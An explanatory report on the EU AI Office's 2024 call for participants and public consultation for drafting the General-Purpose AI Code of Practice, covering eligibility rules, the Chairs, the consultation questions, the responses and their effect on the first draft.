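# The EU AI Office's July 2024 call to help draft the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

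## Why did the AI Office ask outsiders to help write the Code?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary document that AI companies can rely on to show that they comply with part of the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently do a wide range of tasks and which companies can build into many products. Typical examples are large models that generate text, images or video. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, organised the drafting.

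On 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force, the AI Office published two linked invitations. One was a call for expressions of interest in helping to draft the Code (the call). The other was a public questionnaire (the consultation), whose answers were to form the basis of the first draft. The European Commission's post *Have Your Say on Trustworthy General-Purpose AI* presented the two together and addressed both to companies, civil society, academics and rightsholders (authors, publishers and others who own copyright).

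The Act left a great deal of detail open and allowed nine months to settle it, so the AI Office understandably wanted help. Those reasons don't fully explain why it asked so widely, because at the start of July 2024 the Commission seemed ready to begin with the AI companies alone.

### What the Act left open

Under the Act, a model provider is a company or other body that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market. Article 53 sets out the duties of all such providers. They must keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. They must also give certain information to downstream providers, the companies that build someone else's model into their own AI systems. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training content, using the AI Office's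 template. A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence, with the weights and architecture public, is exempt from the documentation duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

Systemic risk is the Act's term for a large-scale risk, for instance to public health, security or fundamental rights, that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Providers must also assess and mitigate the systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

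The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations, or ten million billion billion arithmetic steps. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its number of users, the size and quality of its training data and its level of autonomy. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* explained all of this to applicants in several pages of law before the invitation.

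The Act doesn't tell companies how to meet these duties. For example, a company with a model over the threshold must give it an "adequate" level of cybersecurity and test it with tools "reflecting the state of the art", but the Act doesn't say what would satisfy either phrase. To fill such gaps, Article 56 requires the AI Office to "encourage and facilitate" codes of practice that cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The codes should settle, among other things, how detailed the training summary has to be, which systemic risks exist at EU level and how a provider should assess and manage them. The full wording is in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

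Under Article 56(3), the AI Office "may invite" all model providers, along with national authorities, to participate in drawing up a code. Civil society organisations, industry, academia, downstream providers and independent experts "may support the process". Neither group has a right to take part, and the second has a lesser role than the providers. Yet the AI Office must also aim for codes that take due account of the interests of all interested parties, including affected persons, and it's hard to see how it could do that by talking only to companies. The European Commission's *Recital 116*, in the Act's preamble, likewise states that codes should reflect the state of the art and take a diverse set of perspectives into account. The European AI Office (2024) repeated the phrase in its background paper for the consultation.

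The AI Office also had little time. Codes had to be ready by 2 May 2025, three months before the providers' duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the AI Office can enforce the rules only later, from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for models that were already on the market. But the office, which the Commission had set up only in January 2024, still had to meet the May deadline for specifying good practice in a field where most of the experts worked elsewhere.

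### What a provider gains by relying on the Code

A provider can use its adherence to the Code as evidence that it meets its duties under Articles 53 and 55, until a harmonised standard replaces the Code. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Complying with one, unlike following the Code, gives a provider a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities start by assuming it obeys the law. A provider that uses neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

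Providers whose models pose no systemic risk only have to meet the Article 53 duties. The finished Code is divided the same way. According to the European Commission, its chapters on transparency and copyright are for every provider, while its chapter on safety and security is for the few with the most advanced models.

The Code is voluntary, but signing it has advantages. A year after the call, the AI Office invited providers to sign and promised signatories streamlined compliance (European Commission, *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, 2025). *The AI Act’s GPAI Code* adds that the Commission takes commitments under a code into account when it sets fines, which can reach 3% of turnover or €15 million.

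The possibility of binding rules from Brussels gave providers that disliked the idea good reason to help produce a code that would be judged adequate. Under the Act as it was in 2024, the AI Office and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, would assess whether a finished code adequately covered the duties and would publish their assessment. The Commission could then give the code "general validity within the Union", in the original wording that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, through an implementing act, a binding measure that the Commission adopts under the member states' scrutiny. If no code was final by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could use the same kind of act to impose common rules of its own. In one passage of the call, the AI Office wrote that the Commission "will provide common rules" if the Code fell short, but the wording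 in the Act is "may".

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, has changed part of this. The Commission can no longer approve a code by implementing act or give it general validity. The legislators reasoned, in recital 41 of the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), that codes have limited legal effect and grant no presumption of conformity, so formal approval isn't strictly necessary. Under the new Article 56(6), which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission now assesses whether codes are adequate, "taking utmost account" of the Board's opinion. Previously the AI Office and the Board made this assessment together. Since the AI Office is part of the Commission, this reduces the Board's role. The Omnibus left the power to impose common rules unchanged.

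Under the current law, providers can rely on a code once the Commission has assessed it as adequate. This was unclear during the original process, because the AI Office's call told applicants that providers could rely on the Code "if the Code is approved by the Commission", which left open whether a favourable adequacy assessment would be enough. Article 55(2) still refers to "an approved code of practice", although the approval procedure has been removed. A recital clarifies the point, but it cites Article 54(2), on authorised representatives, where it evidently means 55(2).

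### From a closed start to an open call

Codes of practice came into the Act late. The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. In November 2023, with negotiations nearly over, the French, German and Italian governments were still arguing for self-regulation through codes of conduct instead of untested binding norms. An opinion piece in Euronews (2024) traces the idea of codes to Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible for the Act, who borrowed it from the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation.

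Many auditors thought the first disinformation code, from 2018, had let companies commit to the minimum. The Commission then pushed the companies to do better, included civil society and pressed the participants to accept an independent academic as chair. According to the same piece, the AI Office used this experience as its blueprint.

If so, the blueprint was not yet visible in early July 2024. On 2 July, Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU AI Office delegates codes of practice for AI models*, reported for the news service MLex that external consultants would manage the drafting. Euractiv's *Inside the EU Commission's rush to build codes of practice* put model providers "in the driver's seat", drafting codes that they could later use to demonstrate their own compliance. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Will European Commission let AI providers write their own rules?*, the description of a Euractiv podcast, reported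 that industry would draft the codes itself, together with a consulting firm whose identity was still unknown, and that non-governmental organisations feared a step backwards. These accounts don't quite agree on who would write the codes. Bertuzzi reported only that consultants would manage the process, whereas the podcast description had a consulting firm helping to do the drafting.

*AI office must open to society, academia, businesses* (2024), an 11 July report by the Italian news agency ANSA, quotes a letter in which a group of members of the European Parliament (MEPs) objected that the Commission intended to "initially involve only interested providers" in writing the Code. The group included Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act. The MEPs feared that dominant companies would define the practices on their own terms. They also thought such a code would carry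 less weight outside Europe, where they hoped it would influence how others govern AI. They asked for a process that included civil society and academia alongside business.

The MEPs objected to who would be involved first, and did not accuse the Commission of shutting everyone else out for good. They had some reason to object, because whoever works on a first draft decides much of what later commenters will respond to.

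Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU’s AI Office to make open call for help*, reported the same day that Commissioner Breton had told the lawmakers participation would be through an open call to providers, civil society, academia, industry and copyright holders. Bertuzzi added that the call might come as early as the following week, but it came nineteen days later.

The order of events suggests that the MEPs' letter mattered, but a call that might go out within a week was probably in preparation before the letter became public. The Act's preamble and the disinformation precedent also already supported wider participation. The letter may have led the AI Office to open the drafting to outsiders sooner than it had planned.

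Whatever the AI Office's reasons, the process it announced addressed the complaint about the first draft. Anyone could answer the consultation, and the draft would be based on those answers. Unpaid independent experts would write the text as Chairs and Vice-Chairs. The call left "logistical and administrative tasks" to outside contractors. Euronews (2025) later reported that this work went to Wavestone, Intellera and the think tank CEPS. Providers would keep one privilege, separate workshops with the Chairs in each drafting round, because the Code was mainly addressed to them. Other participants would receive the minutes.

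### The timetable as announced

In its press release of 30 July, *Commission launches consultation on the Code of Practice for general-purpose Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the European Commission said it expected to finalise the Code by April 2025. This schedule left almost no room for delay. A closing meeting in April would come at most a few weeks before the legal deadline of 2 May, and the adequacy assessment still had to follow before the duties applied in August. The consultation period was short too. Euronews (2024) reported in early August that industry groups were already asking for at least two more weeks to respond, and the AI Office gave them eight more days. The Code came out on 10 July 2025.

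The steps below come from the European Commission's announcement of the call, with the consultation's dates added. The Plenary, made up of all admitted participants, would meet online and divide into four working groups.

| Date | Planned step |
|---|---|
| 30 July 2024 | The AI Office opens the call and the consultation |
| 25 August 2024 | The call closes |
| 10 September 2024 | The consultation closes (the AI Office later moved this to 18 September) |
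| September 2024 | The Plenary holds its first meeting; the Chairs then prepare a first draft from the consultation answers |
| September 2024 to April 2025 | The Plenary meets for three drafting rounds, with two weeks for written comments in each; providers also attend their workshops |
| April 2025 | The Chairs present the final Code at a closing Plenary, where providers can say whether they expect to use it |
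| After publication | The AI Office and the AI Board assess whether the Code is adequate |

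## Who could take part, and who did?

Anyone could apply to join the Plenary, but the AI Office checked each application against a set of tests that varied with the kind of applicant. Applicants had to supply the evidence themselves. Organisations of every kind also had to be in the EU's Transparency Register, a public list of bodies that try to influence EU policy. The European AI Office set out the other requirements in the call:

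| Applicant | Link to the EU | What else the applicant had to show |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Existing or planned operations | That it met the AI Act's definition of a provider |
| Downstream provider | Existing or planned operations | A legitimate interest, which followed from building on someone else's model |
| Other industry body, such as a trade association | Existing or planned operations | A legitimate interest: the Code would affect its members or activities |
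| Academic, independent expert or related expert organisation | None | Expertise in at least one working group's topic |
| Civil society, rightsholder or other stakeholder body | An establishment or physical presence | A legitimate interest, and proof that it represented a wider group the Code would affect |

"Planned operations" had to be more than an intention. A model provider that was not yet in Europe could qualify if, for instance, it had released a model elsewhere and taken genuine steps to open an EU establishment or appoint a legal representative. For downstream providers and industry bodies, a partnership or commercial agreement in the EU could be enough to count as "existing operations". Academics and independent experts joined as individuals and did not speak for their employers.

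### Four invented applicants

For example, a California developer that sells access to a language model in America and has begun to set up a subsidiary in Dublin would qualify as a model provider. It could therefore attend the provider workshops as well as the Plenary, and say at the closing meeting whether it expects to use the Code.

A professor in Michigan who has published on testing language models also qualifies, even with no link to Europe, and can volunteer to be a Chair.

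A digital rights group in Nairobi with several thousand members does not qualify as a civil society organisation, because it has no presence in the EU. Unlike the Californian company, it can't qualify by planning to open an office there. However, a staff member with relevant publications could apply as an independent expert, or the group could apply as an expert organisation, based on its knowledge rather than its membership. Partnership on AI, a non-profit headquartered in San Francisco, may have joined as an expert organisation. It took part in the plenary sessions and contributed to all four working groups.

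The last case is a small publisher in Lisbon whose books have ended up in training data. It is in the EU and has an obvious interest, but on a plain reading of the rules it could not take part on that basis, because it represents only itself. The AI Office encouraged such applicants to work through an organisation that represented their interests. If the publisher had built a search tool for its catalogue on a general-purpose AI model, however, it would apparently have qualified as a downstream provider.

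These cases are invented, and the conclusions below are this report's, not the AI Office's. The rules were easiest to meet for companies with a model or a product and for people with academic or professional credentials, and hardest for campaign groups outside the EU and individual rightsholders. This follows partly from the Act, which gives model providers the leading role and everyone else a supporting one, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out.

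The AI Office applied stricter tests to stakeholder organisations partly because, it argued, the Code's commitments would affect them only if they were present in the EU. The Act does ask for codes that consider affected persons "at Union level". Requiring organisations to be representative also kept the numbers manageable, since thousands of publishers might otherwise have applied. Anyone the AI Office turned away could still answer the consultation.

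It is harder to justify admitting companies that plan to operate in the EU but not campaign groups that plan to do so, since it isn't obvious why the companies would have enough at stake to take part and the groups too little. Requiring a presence in the EU also fits poorly with the MEPs' hope, expressed in July, that the Code would influence how other countries govern AI.

### Four working groups and a repeated cycle

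The AI Office divided the Plenary's work among four working groups. Working Group 1 dealt with transparency and copyright, the subjects of the Article 53 duties. Working Group 2 was to settle a list of systemic risks, starting from a proposal by the AI Office, and decide how to assess them, using methods such as model evaluations and adversarial testing. Working Group 3 covered technical measures to reduce those risks, including cybersecurity. Working Group 4 covered how a company should manage risk internally and report serious incidents.

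Three of the four working groups dealt with duties that apply only to the few providers of models with systemic risk. Working Group 1 handled the rules that apply to all providers and nearly everything rightsholders cared about, though the AI Office gave it two co-chairs, one for transparency and one for copyright.

Participants could join as many groups as they liked, provided they followed the meetings and contributed. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* puts each group at about 300 people. That makes about 1,200 places across the four groups for roughly 1,000 participants, so if everyone joined at least one group, most joined only one.

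In each of the three planned drafting rounds, participants could comment on the Chairs' latest draft at a working group meeting or in writing. In some later announcements, the AI Office referred to four rounds, apparently because it counted the preparation of the first draft as a round.

The call mentions no vote. Participants were to look for common ground, and the final Code was to reflect their submissions "as far as possible" while still putting the law into practice convincingly. In effect, the Chairs would decide which comments to adopt. It was therefore very useful to be able to explain a point to them directly, and model providers could do so regularly at the provider workshops.

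The first workshop was set for 23 October 2024, and the first draft of the Code was due in the week of 4 November. According to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), the Chairs and Vice-Chairs would lead the discussion with guiding questions, some of them based on the providers' answers to the consultation. Everyone had been able to answer the consultation, but only the providers had a workshop to discuss their answers with the Chairs and Vice-Chairs before the first draft.

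The meeting was to follow Chatham House rules, under which people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The minutes for other participants would be "high-level", which suggests a summary of themes. That is a reasonable trade-off for candour, though other participants would be unable to tell which company had asked for what.

Zenner and Kutterer (2024) had already predicted in August, in *Pivotal moment for EU AI regulation*, that the extra workshops would let the AI companies "dominate the drafting process". Kai Zenner ran the office of a German MEP and had worked on the Act's negotiations, and Cornelia Kutterer was managing director of the consultancy Considerati. They still called the overall arrangement sound.

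Member states followed the work through the AI Board, and the AI Office could invite other public bodies that assess the risks of general-purpose AI models to attend the Plenary as observers. According to the European Commission's web page on the process, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the office invited agencies "from all over the world". Plenary participants could also comment on the AI Office's template for the summary of training content, a related document outside the Code.

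### How the AI Office chose the Chairs

Academics and other independent experts could use the same application form to volunteer to be Chair or Vice-Chair. The AI Office said it would judge them on their expertise in a working group's topic, their ability to do the job (for example, experience running large discussions or condensing many people's comments) and their independence. Candidates could not have any financial or other interest that might affect their impartiality, and they had to declare any interests connected with the Code. The AI Office said it might publish the successful candidates' declarations and CVs.

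The posts were unpaid and required work every week, with some intensive periods, between September 2024 and April 2025. This probably limited the candidates to people whose employer or funder would allow them the time away.

The call described the Chairs' main task as synthesising other people's submissions. Zenner and Kutterer more bluntly called the Chairs the "de facto pen holders" and argued that their independence would be crucial to the credibility of the exercise. That seems right, because when hundreds of people comment on a text and many disagree, whoever synthesises the comments has to choose between them.

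On 30 September, the European Commission (2024) named thirteen people and said it had also considered geographical diversity and gender balance. The countries below are the ones it listed.

| Working group | Chair or co-chairs | Vice-Chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver (Spain), ELLIS Alicante Foundation; Alexander Peukert (Germany), Goethe University Frankfurt | Rishi Bommasani (US), Stanford University; Céline Castets-Renard (France), University of Ottawa |
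| 2. Risk identification and assessment | Matthias Samwald (Austria), Medical University of Vienna | Marta Ziosi (Italy), University of Oxford; Alexander Zacherl (Germany), independent systems designer |
| 3. Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio (Canada), Université de Montréal | Daniel Privitera (Italy and Germany), KIRA Center, Berlin; Nitarshan Rajkumar (Canada), University of Cambridge |
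| 4. Internal risk management and governance | Marietje Schaake (Netherlands), Stanford University | Markus Anderljung (Sweden), Center for a New American Security; Anka Reuel (Germany), Stanford University |

Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, was the best known. Schaake had spent ten years in the European Parliament. Peukert and Castets-Renard, both law professors, handled copyright. Several others came from AI safety policy. Rajkumar had co-founded the UK's AI Safety Institute, and Zacherl had helped build its technical teams. Privitera was lead writer of an international scientific report on AI safety, and Oliver was an adviser to it. Zacherl had earlier worked at DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, so past employment with a model provider evidently did not disqualify candidates. The call provided for one Chair to coordinate all four groups, but the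 published list did not identify that person.

MediaLaws reports that choosing people who were not all EU citizens, or not all at EU institutions, set off a debate about foreign influence on an EU process. The Commission listed ten of the thirteen under an EU country, but only four had their main listed post at an institution in the EU, in Alicante, Frankfurt, Vienna and Berlin. Three were at Stanford.

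Zenner and Kutterer had argued for foreign experts before the appointments. They wrote that many of the leading AI safety specialists worked outside the EU, and that internationally known Chairs would make it easier for non-EU companies to accept the code. They also wanted strong EU representation. The argument for outside expertise looks stronger than the concern about nationality, because mostly American companies would have to sign the code and the Commission would still judge the finished text.

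### How many people came

By 6 September 2024, the AI Office had received expressions of interest from almost 1,000 "organisations and individuals worldwide" and was still checking who was eligible, according to the European Commission's *AI Office received strong interest for participation* (2024). Nearly 1,000 people attended the online kick-off meeting on 30 September. Only eligible stakeholders who had applied by the August deadline could attend, according to the Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place* (2024).

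These announcements don't include the number of applicants the AI Office rejected. The applicant and participant figures suggest that almost everyone who applied got in, and the Commission's process page supports this by describing the nearly 1,000 kick-off participants as the eligible respondents to the call. But both figures are rounded, and they may not count the same thing. An organisation that sent three people to the meeting may have been counted as one applicant and three attendees. The AI Office could therefore have rejected a handful of applicants or a good many more.

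The best available split between organisations and individuals comes from *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, and the German organisation LobbyControl. It reports that over 1,000 stakeholders expressed interest and that the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations. As many as 600 of the participants were individuals if the total counts each organisation once, but fewer were if it counts everyone an organisation sent.

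The European Partnership for Democracy reports in *Democracy and Electoral Processes* (2025) that civil society made up 11% of participants and industry nearly half, and complains that the "other" category is unclear. It doesn't say where the figures come from or whether they count people or organisations, so they are a rough guide at best.

Model providers were a small minority. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the reported list of workshop invitees, which implies a little over thirty providers among nearly 400 organisations. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers, which was correct by headcount. But headcount matters much less in a process without votes, and the providers were the ones with their own workshops.

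The Commission's process page links to a list of the professional organisations that took part, but the announcements do not break down participants by category or country. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council, a participant, told Corporate Europe Observatory that she had asked for a full list of the individuals involved and not received one. In December 2025 the researcher Mateus Carvalho requested the same information through AsktheEU, a website for public requests to EU institutions. The correspondence indicates that the Commission holds a list of all participants and the slides it had shown the Plenary on the applications and the selection. The Commission asked Carvalho to narrow the request to fifteen documents, and after he objected to that limit it sent him three batches of files.

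## What did the consultation ask, and what came back?

The AI Office asked 28 questions through an online form in English, which was open to anyone. Respondents could skip any question. Several later published their completed forms. The copy from COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain, contains all of the European AI Office's *Multi-stakeholder Consultation Future-Proof AI Act* (2024). The questions followed the order of the four working groups, with three more at the end on measuring compliance and updating the Code.

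### Questions 1 to 9: documents, copyright and training data

The first four questions were about documentation. The Act lists items that a model provider must document for downstream providers and the authorities, such as the model's intended tasks, architecture and licence. The AI Office asked respondents to tick the items for which good practice already existed, and then to suggest items missing from the lists. It didn't ask whether they supported documenting the listed items, because the Act already required it.

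Questions 5 and 6 covered copyright. Under EU law, companies may copy works for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large amounts of content) if they have lawful access to the works and the rightsholder has not opted out. The AI Office asked what a provider's copyright policy should contain, with options ranging from a complaints procedure to getting permission from rightsholders. It also asked which technologies could detect opt-outs for a whole website, for a single work or across many rightsholders at once.

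Questions 7 to 9 were about the public summary of training content. Respondents chose which kinds of sources a provider should list, such as scraped web pages, licensed works or users' data, and how much detail it should give. They could also explain what a provider would be justified in keeping secret.

### Questions 10 to 28: systemic risk and review

In question 10, the AI Office proposed a list of systemic risks. Four came from malfunctions: bias and discrimination, misinformation and harm to privacy, major accidents, and loss of control. Loss of control covered unintended problems in keeping a model aligned with what people want, including models that replicate themselves or train other models. Three risks came from malicious use: disinformation, cyber offence, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A group of "other" risks covered effects on public health,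 democratic processes, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

Respondents could answer that the list of risks was comprehensive, that it needed further or more specific risks, or that they didn't know, but there was no option to say it was too long. The comment box apparently opened only for people who wanted additions, so anyone who thought loss of control was too speculative to include had to say so elsewhere.

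In Question 11, the AI Office asked about the sources of these risks, such as a model's autonomy or its access to tools. It then set out 51 measures in four tables and asked how far respondents agreed that providers should take each one.

| Question | Measures listed | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 13. Risk assessment | 9 | Setting limits on acceptable risk; forecasting a model's capabilities; safety cases, which are arguments that a model stays within the limits |
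| 15. Model evaluation | 11 | Testing at several points during development; using independent external evaluators; publishing results |
| 19. Technical mitigation | 11 | Controlling the quality of training data; removing harmful capabilities from a trained model; labelling AI-generated content |
| 23. Internal governance | 20 | Protecting whistleblowers; third-party audits; checking who the customers are; releasing a model in stages |

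Most of the other questions in this part asked for links to good examples, for the greatest challenges a provider would face, or for ways to adapt the measures to small companies.

In questions 26 and 27, the AI Office asked for key performance indicators, or measures of whether a company was keeping its commitments, and asked how these should vary with company size. In question 28, respondents ranked what should prompt a revision of the Code: fixed intervals, alerts from experts and others, and independent monitoring of the technology.

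### What the form made easy and hard to express

Comment boxes for substantive questions held 700 characters, or roughly 100 words, which is very little space for questions such as number 17, on the greatest challenges in assessing systemic risk. The limit suited people with a settled position and a short demand better than people who wanted to explain a difficulty.

Respondents with more to contribute could upload one Word document, using a template with a section for each working group. The template had columns for an objective, a measure, a performance indicator and a justification, so the AI Office evidently wanted text it could turn into a code. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, submitted ten pages on the template. It filled in two objectives for each of the first two working groups, wrote "See free format text below" in the remaining columns and argued its case in prose.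 It entered "N/A" for the working groups on risk mitigation and internal governance.

The four tables offered two grades of agreement but only one of disagreement, which makes the results harder to interpret. Respondents could choose "strongly agree", "somewhat agree", "neither agree nor disagree", "disagree" or "I don't know". With no "somewhat disagree" option, some people with mild doubts will have chosen "somewhat agree". If the AI Office then added the two kinds of agreement together, a figure of 90% could mean that nearly everyone thought a measure essential or that most people merely found it acceptable.

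Respondents could also approve all 51 measures without ranking them or considering their combined burden. Those who agreed that providers should take a measure did not necessarily agree that the Code should commit them to it.

### The dispute over the deadline

Ten trade associations, including DOT Europe, BSA and CCIA, asked for at least two more weeks to reply. They argued that the summer recess limited their ability to make meaningful contributions, and they wanted time to include the views of the wider industry (Kroet, 2024, *Tech industry wants more time to reply to AI consultation*).

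The AI Office moved the deadline from 10 to 18 September, a little over half the extension requested. *Extension of EU consultation for AI Code of Conduct* (2024), a notice from the Bavarian innovation agency Bayern Innovativ, is dated 4 September, so the extension was public at least six days before the original deadline.

The associations had a fair point, since a trade body can't easily agree a position on 28 technical questions while its members are on holiday. Small charities and authors' societies had the same problem, and fewer staff to draft a reply. But a full two-week extension would have moved the deadline to 24 September, only six days before the kick-off meeting where the AI Office presented the first results.

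### What the 427 replies showed

The European AI Office's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives the exact number of submissions as 427. The European Commission's *Industry, academia and civil society contribute to the work* (2024) put the number at almost 430, and some later Commission documents give "over 430" without explaining the difference.

The most detailed public account of the results comes from CEPIC (2024), an association of picture agencies that published notes after its executive director attended the kick-off meeting. According to CEPIC, 32% of respondents came from industry, 25% were rightsholders, 16% came from civil society and 13% from academia. It doesn't account for the remaining 14%. About 250 respondents were organisations based in the EU, and at least half of all respondents were start-ups or organisations with fewer than 49 employees.

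In its notes, CEPIC also mentions "over 1,000 written submissions", apparently confusing submissions with the number of people who applied to join the drafting. It attributes its seat at the meeting to its consultation reply, although admission depended on the separate call. Its percentages are plausible, but a comparison with the questionnaire shows that its descriptions of what they measure are sometimes misleading.

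CEPIC reports about 50% "support" for three transparency measures: describing a model's intended tasks, its licence, and the type and format of its inputs and outputs. These items match questions 1 and 3, where a tick meant that good practice already existed. On that reading, only about half the respondents thought companies were already documenting even the best-covered items well. The rest may have seen no good practice, not known, or not answered.

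CEPIC then lists three "measures" with 70% to 80% support, the first of which is the use of publicly available content scraped from the internet. These are answer options from question 7, which asked what the training summary should cover. Most respondents wanted providers to *disclose* their use of scraped content, but CEPIC's wording suggests that a group that was one-quarter rightsholders overwhelmingly endorsed scraping.

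The figures of about 90% do show support for two measures in question 19: data governance, and designing models to be reliable, fair and secure. Hardly anyone would object to either in principle, and the lopsided scale made approval even easier. CEPIC describes a longer list from the same question as "top priorities", but it contains eight of the eleven measures, in the order they appeared on the form, so it is probably a list of everything that did well. The three missing measures are labelling AI-generated content, controlling access to tools and levels of autonomy, and mitigations relating to the model's architecture, tools or autonomy.

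Few model providers replied, so their views could also be hidden in the overall percentages. A later request for the documents refers to 22 responses from model providers, about 5% of the total. If all 22 had rejected a measure that every other respondent supported, approval would still have been about 95%.

The AI Office compared the groups and found disagreement. According to CADE's *EU GPAI Code of Practice drafting sparks disagreements*, a short report from a civil society project, providers were less willing to share information even about open datasets, while other respondents favoured disclosing data sources such as licensed and scraped content. The two sides also differed over strict risk measures such as third-party audits. This is consistent with CEPIC's notes, which do not list third-party audits among the governance measures with broad agreement.

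### Three replies compared

The published replies show why respondents disagreed about copyright and data. COMMUNIA accepted that rightsholders could opt out of AI training and focused on making this workable. It wanted providers to recognise a small number of standard opt-out signals, for websites and for individual works, and recommended a public registry. It said an opt-out should stop providers from using a work in new models, but should not require them to remove it from models they had already trained, which it considered technically impossible. It also wanted protection for users, because automatic copyright filters often block lawful quotations and parodies.

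The Society of Audiovisual Authors, whose member organisations manage rights for more than 167,000 screenwriters and directors, rejected this approach. It told the AI Office that the text and data mining exception could not justify all the copying involved in training generative AI, and that individual authors had no convenient way to opt out. It proposed that providers buy licences from the organisations that collect royalties on authors' behalf. It reported that several of these organisations had already reserved their members' rights, but that the international AI companies didn't seem interested in negotiating.

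The Center for Data Innovation didn't want the Code to add copyright burdens beyond existing law or prescribe a particular technology. It argued that companies building on a model needed detailed information about it but most of the public did not, and that published training data would be of little use to people without the expertise to interpret it. The last argument is weak for rightsholders, because a film director can recognise the name of a website that hosts her films without understanding how a model works.

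The positions on trade secrets were closer than they first appear. COMMUNIA thought secrecy should not prevent disclosure of anything it had asked for. The Society of Audiovisual Authors wanted public lists of scraped websites and licensors, but accepted that providers could share further details confidentially during licensing negotiations.

COMMUNIA and the Society did not comment on systemic risk, but Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights group, did. It told the European AI Office that the risk list should cover the full range of fundamental rights, and that the test should be whether a right had been infringed, because affected people would struggle to prove harm. It also wanted independent assessors to help decide which risks were unacceptable. The Center for Data Innovation wanted obligations to focus on observed risks and to keep "speculative" ones separate.

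The Homo Digitalis comment on opt-out technology matches COMMUNIA's almost word for word until the last sentence. The two groups probably worked from a shared text, which is common and legitimate in public consultations, but it means the 427 replies were not all independent.

### Did the AI Office publish the results?

The AI Office promised on the form to publish a summary based on aggregated data, and warned that it might also publish the replies themselves. At the kick-off meeting, the European Commission said it would publish the results in autumn 2024.

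In January 2025 Robert Gorwa, a researcher at the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, formally requested every reply. The correspondence is public under the title *Consultation on 'Trustworthy General-Purpose AI'*. The Commission missed both its original deadline of 29 January and the extended deadline of 19 February. After a further message from the Commission, Gorwa narrowed the request to the 22 documents from model providers. He argued that the Commission did not need to consult the companies or redact anything, because every respondent had accepted that replies might become public. His argument seems largely right, though the Commission would still have had to remove the names of individuals who had asked for anonymity.

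Gorwa then had to follow up with the Commission twice. It eventually sent one message with five attachments and another with fourteen. The public record doesn't show what the attachments contained, so it is unclear how many of the 22 documents he received.

The request strongly suggests that the full set of replies was not public in early 2025. The AI Office may never have published the summary either. In late March 2025, the European Commission's page on the drafting process linked to the announcement of the consultation but not to any results. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) gives the number of replies but doesn't mention a summary of them. These omissions don't prove that the summary was never published.

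### Traces in the first draft

The AI Office had promised that the replies would form the basis of the first draft, which came out in November 2024. In the European AI Office's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the Chairs listed the consultation as an input alongside existing good practice, the provider workshop, international agreements and, "most importantly", the Act itself. They did not attribute any measure to a reply, so the only way to look for an effect is to compare the draft with the questionnaire and the published answers.

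The risk list changed noticeably:

| Risk in question 10 | Treatment in the first draft |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Kept |
| Cyber offence | Kept |
| Loss of control | Kept, with a shorter definition about powerful autonomous models |
| Disinformation and misinformation | Combined under persuasion and manipulation |
| Bias and discrimination | Narrowed to large-scale illegal discrimination |
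| Harm to privacy; major accidents | Moved to a list of further risks that providers "may" identify |
| Not on the list | Added: using models to automate AI research and development |

Neither Homo Digitalis nor the Center for Data Innovation got what it wanted. Fundamental rights in general ended up on the optional list, while the Chairs kept loss of control and added a risk that was at least as forward-looking. Other respondents may have asked for these changes, but outsiders can't check without the replies.

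The AI Office's own wording had a clearer influence on the draft. Six of the eight sources of risk listed in question 11 reappear in it, some almost verbatim. The draft omits the other two, the amount of computation and the training data set. Some of this overlap would have occurred anyway, because the questionnaire and the draft both drew on the Act.

On copyright, the Chairs required providers to obey robots.txt, the file that lists which parts of a website automated crawlers should not access. Providers also had to make best efforts to respect other machine-readable opt-outs, including those attached to individual works. These rules were close to what COMMUNIA and Homo Digitalis had asked for. The Chairs did not adopt COMMUNIA's safeguards for quotation and parody, or the licensing system that the Society of Audiovisual Authors wanted.

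The Chairs sided in principle with the non-providers in the dispute over outside scrutiny. The draft included independent expert testing before a model's release, but they left open when it was appropriate and who was qualified to do it.

The answers to the last three questions had the least visible effect. The Chairs left out most performance indicators for lack of time, and the draft had no section on how to review the Code.

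### Traces in the training-data template

The link is much better documented for the template, which the Commission described as "based on the outcome" of the consultation. The template also matters more legally. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says providers must use it, whereas the Code is voluntary.

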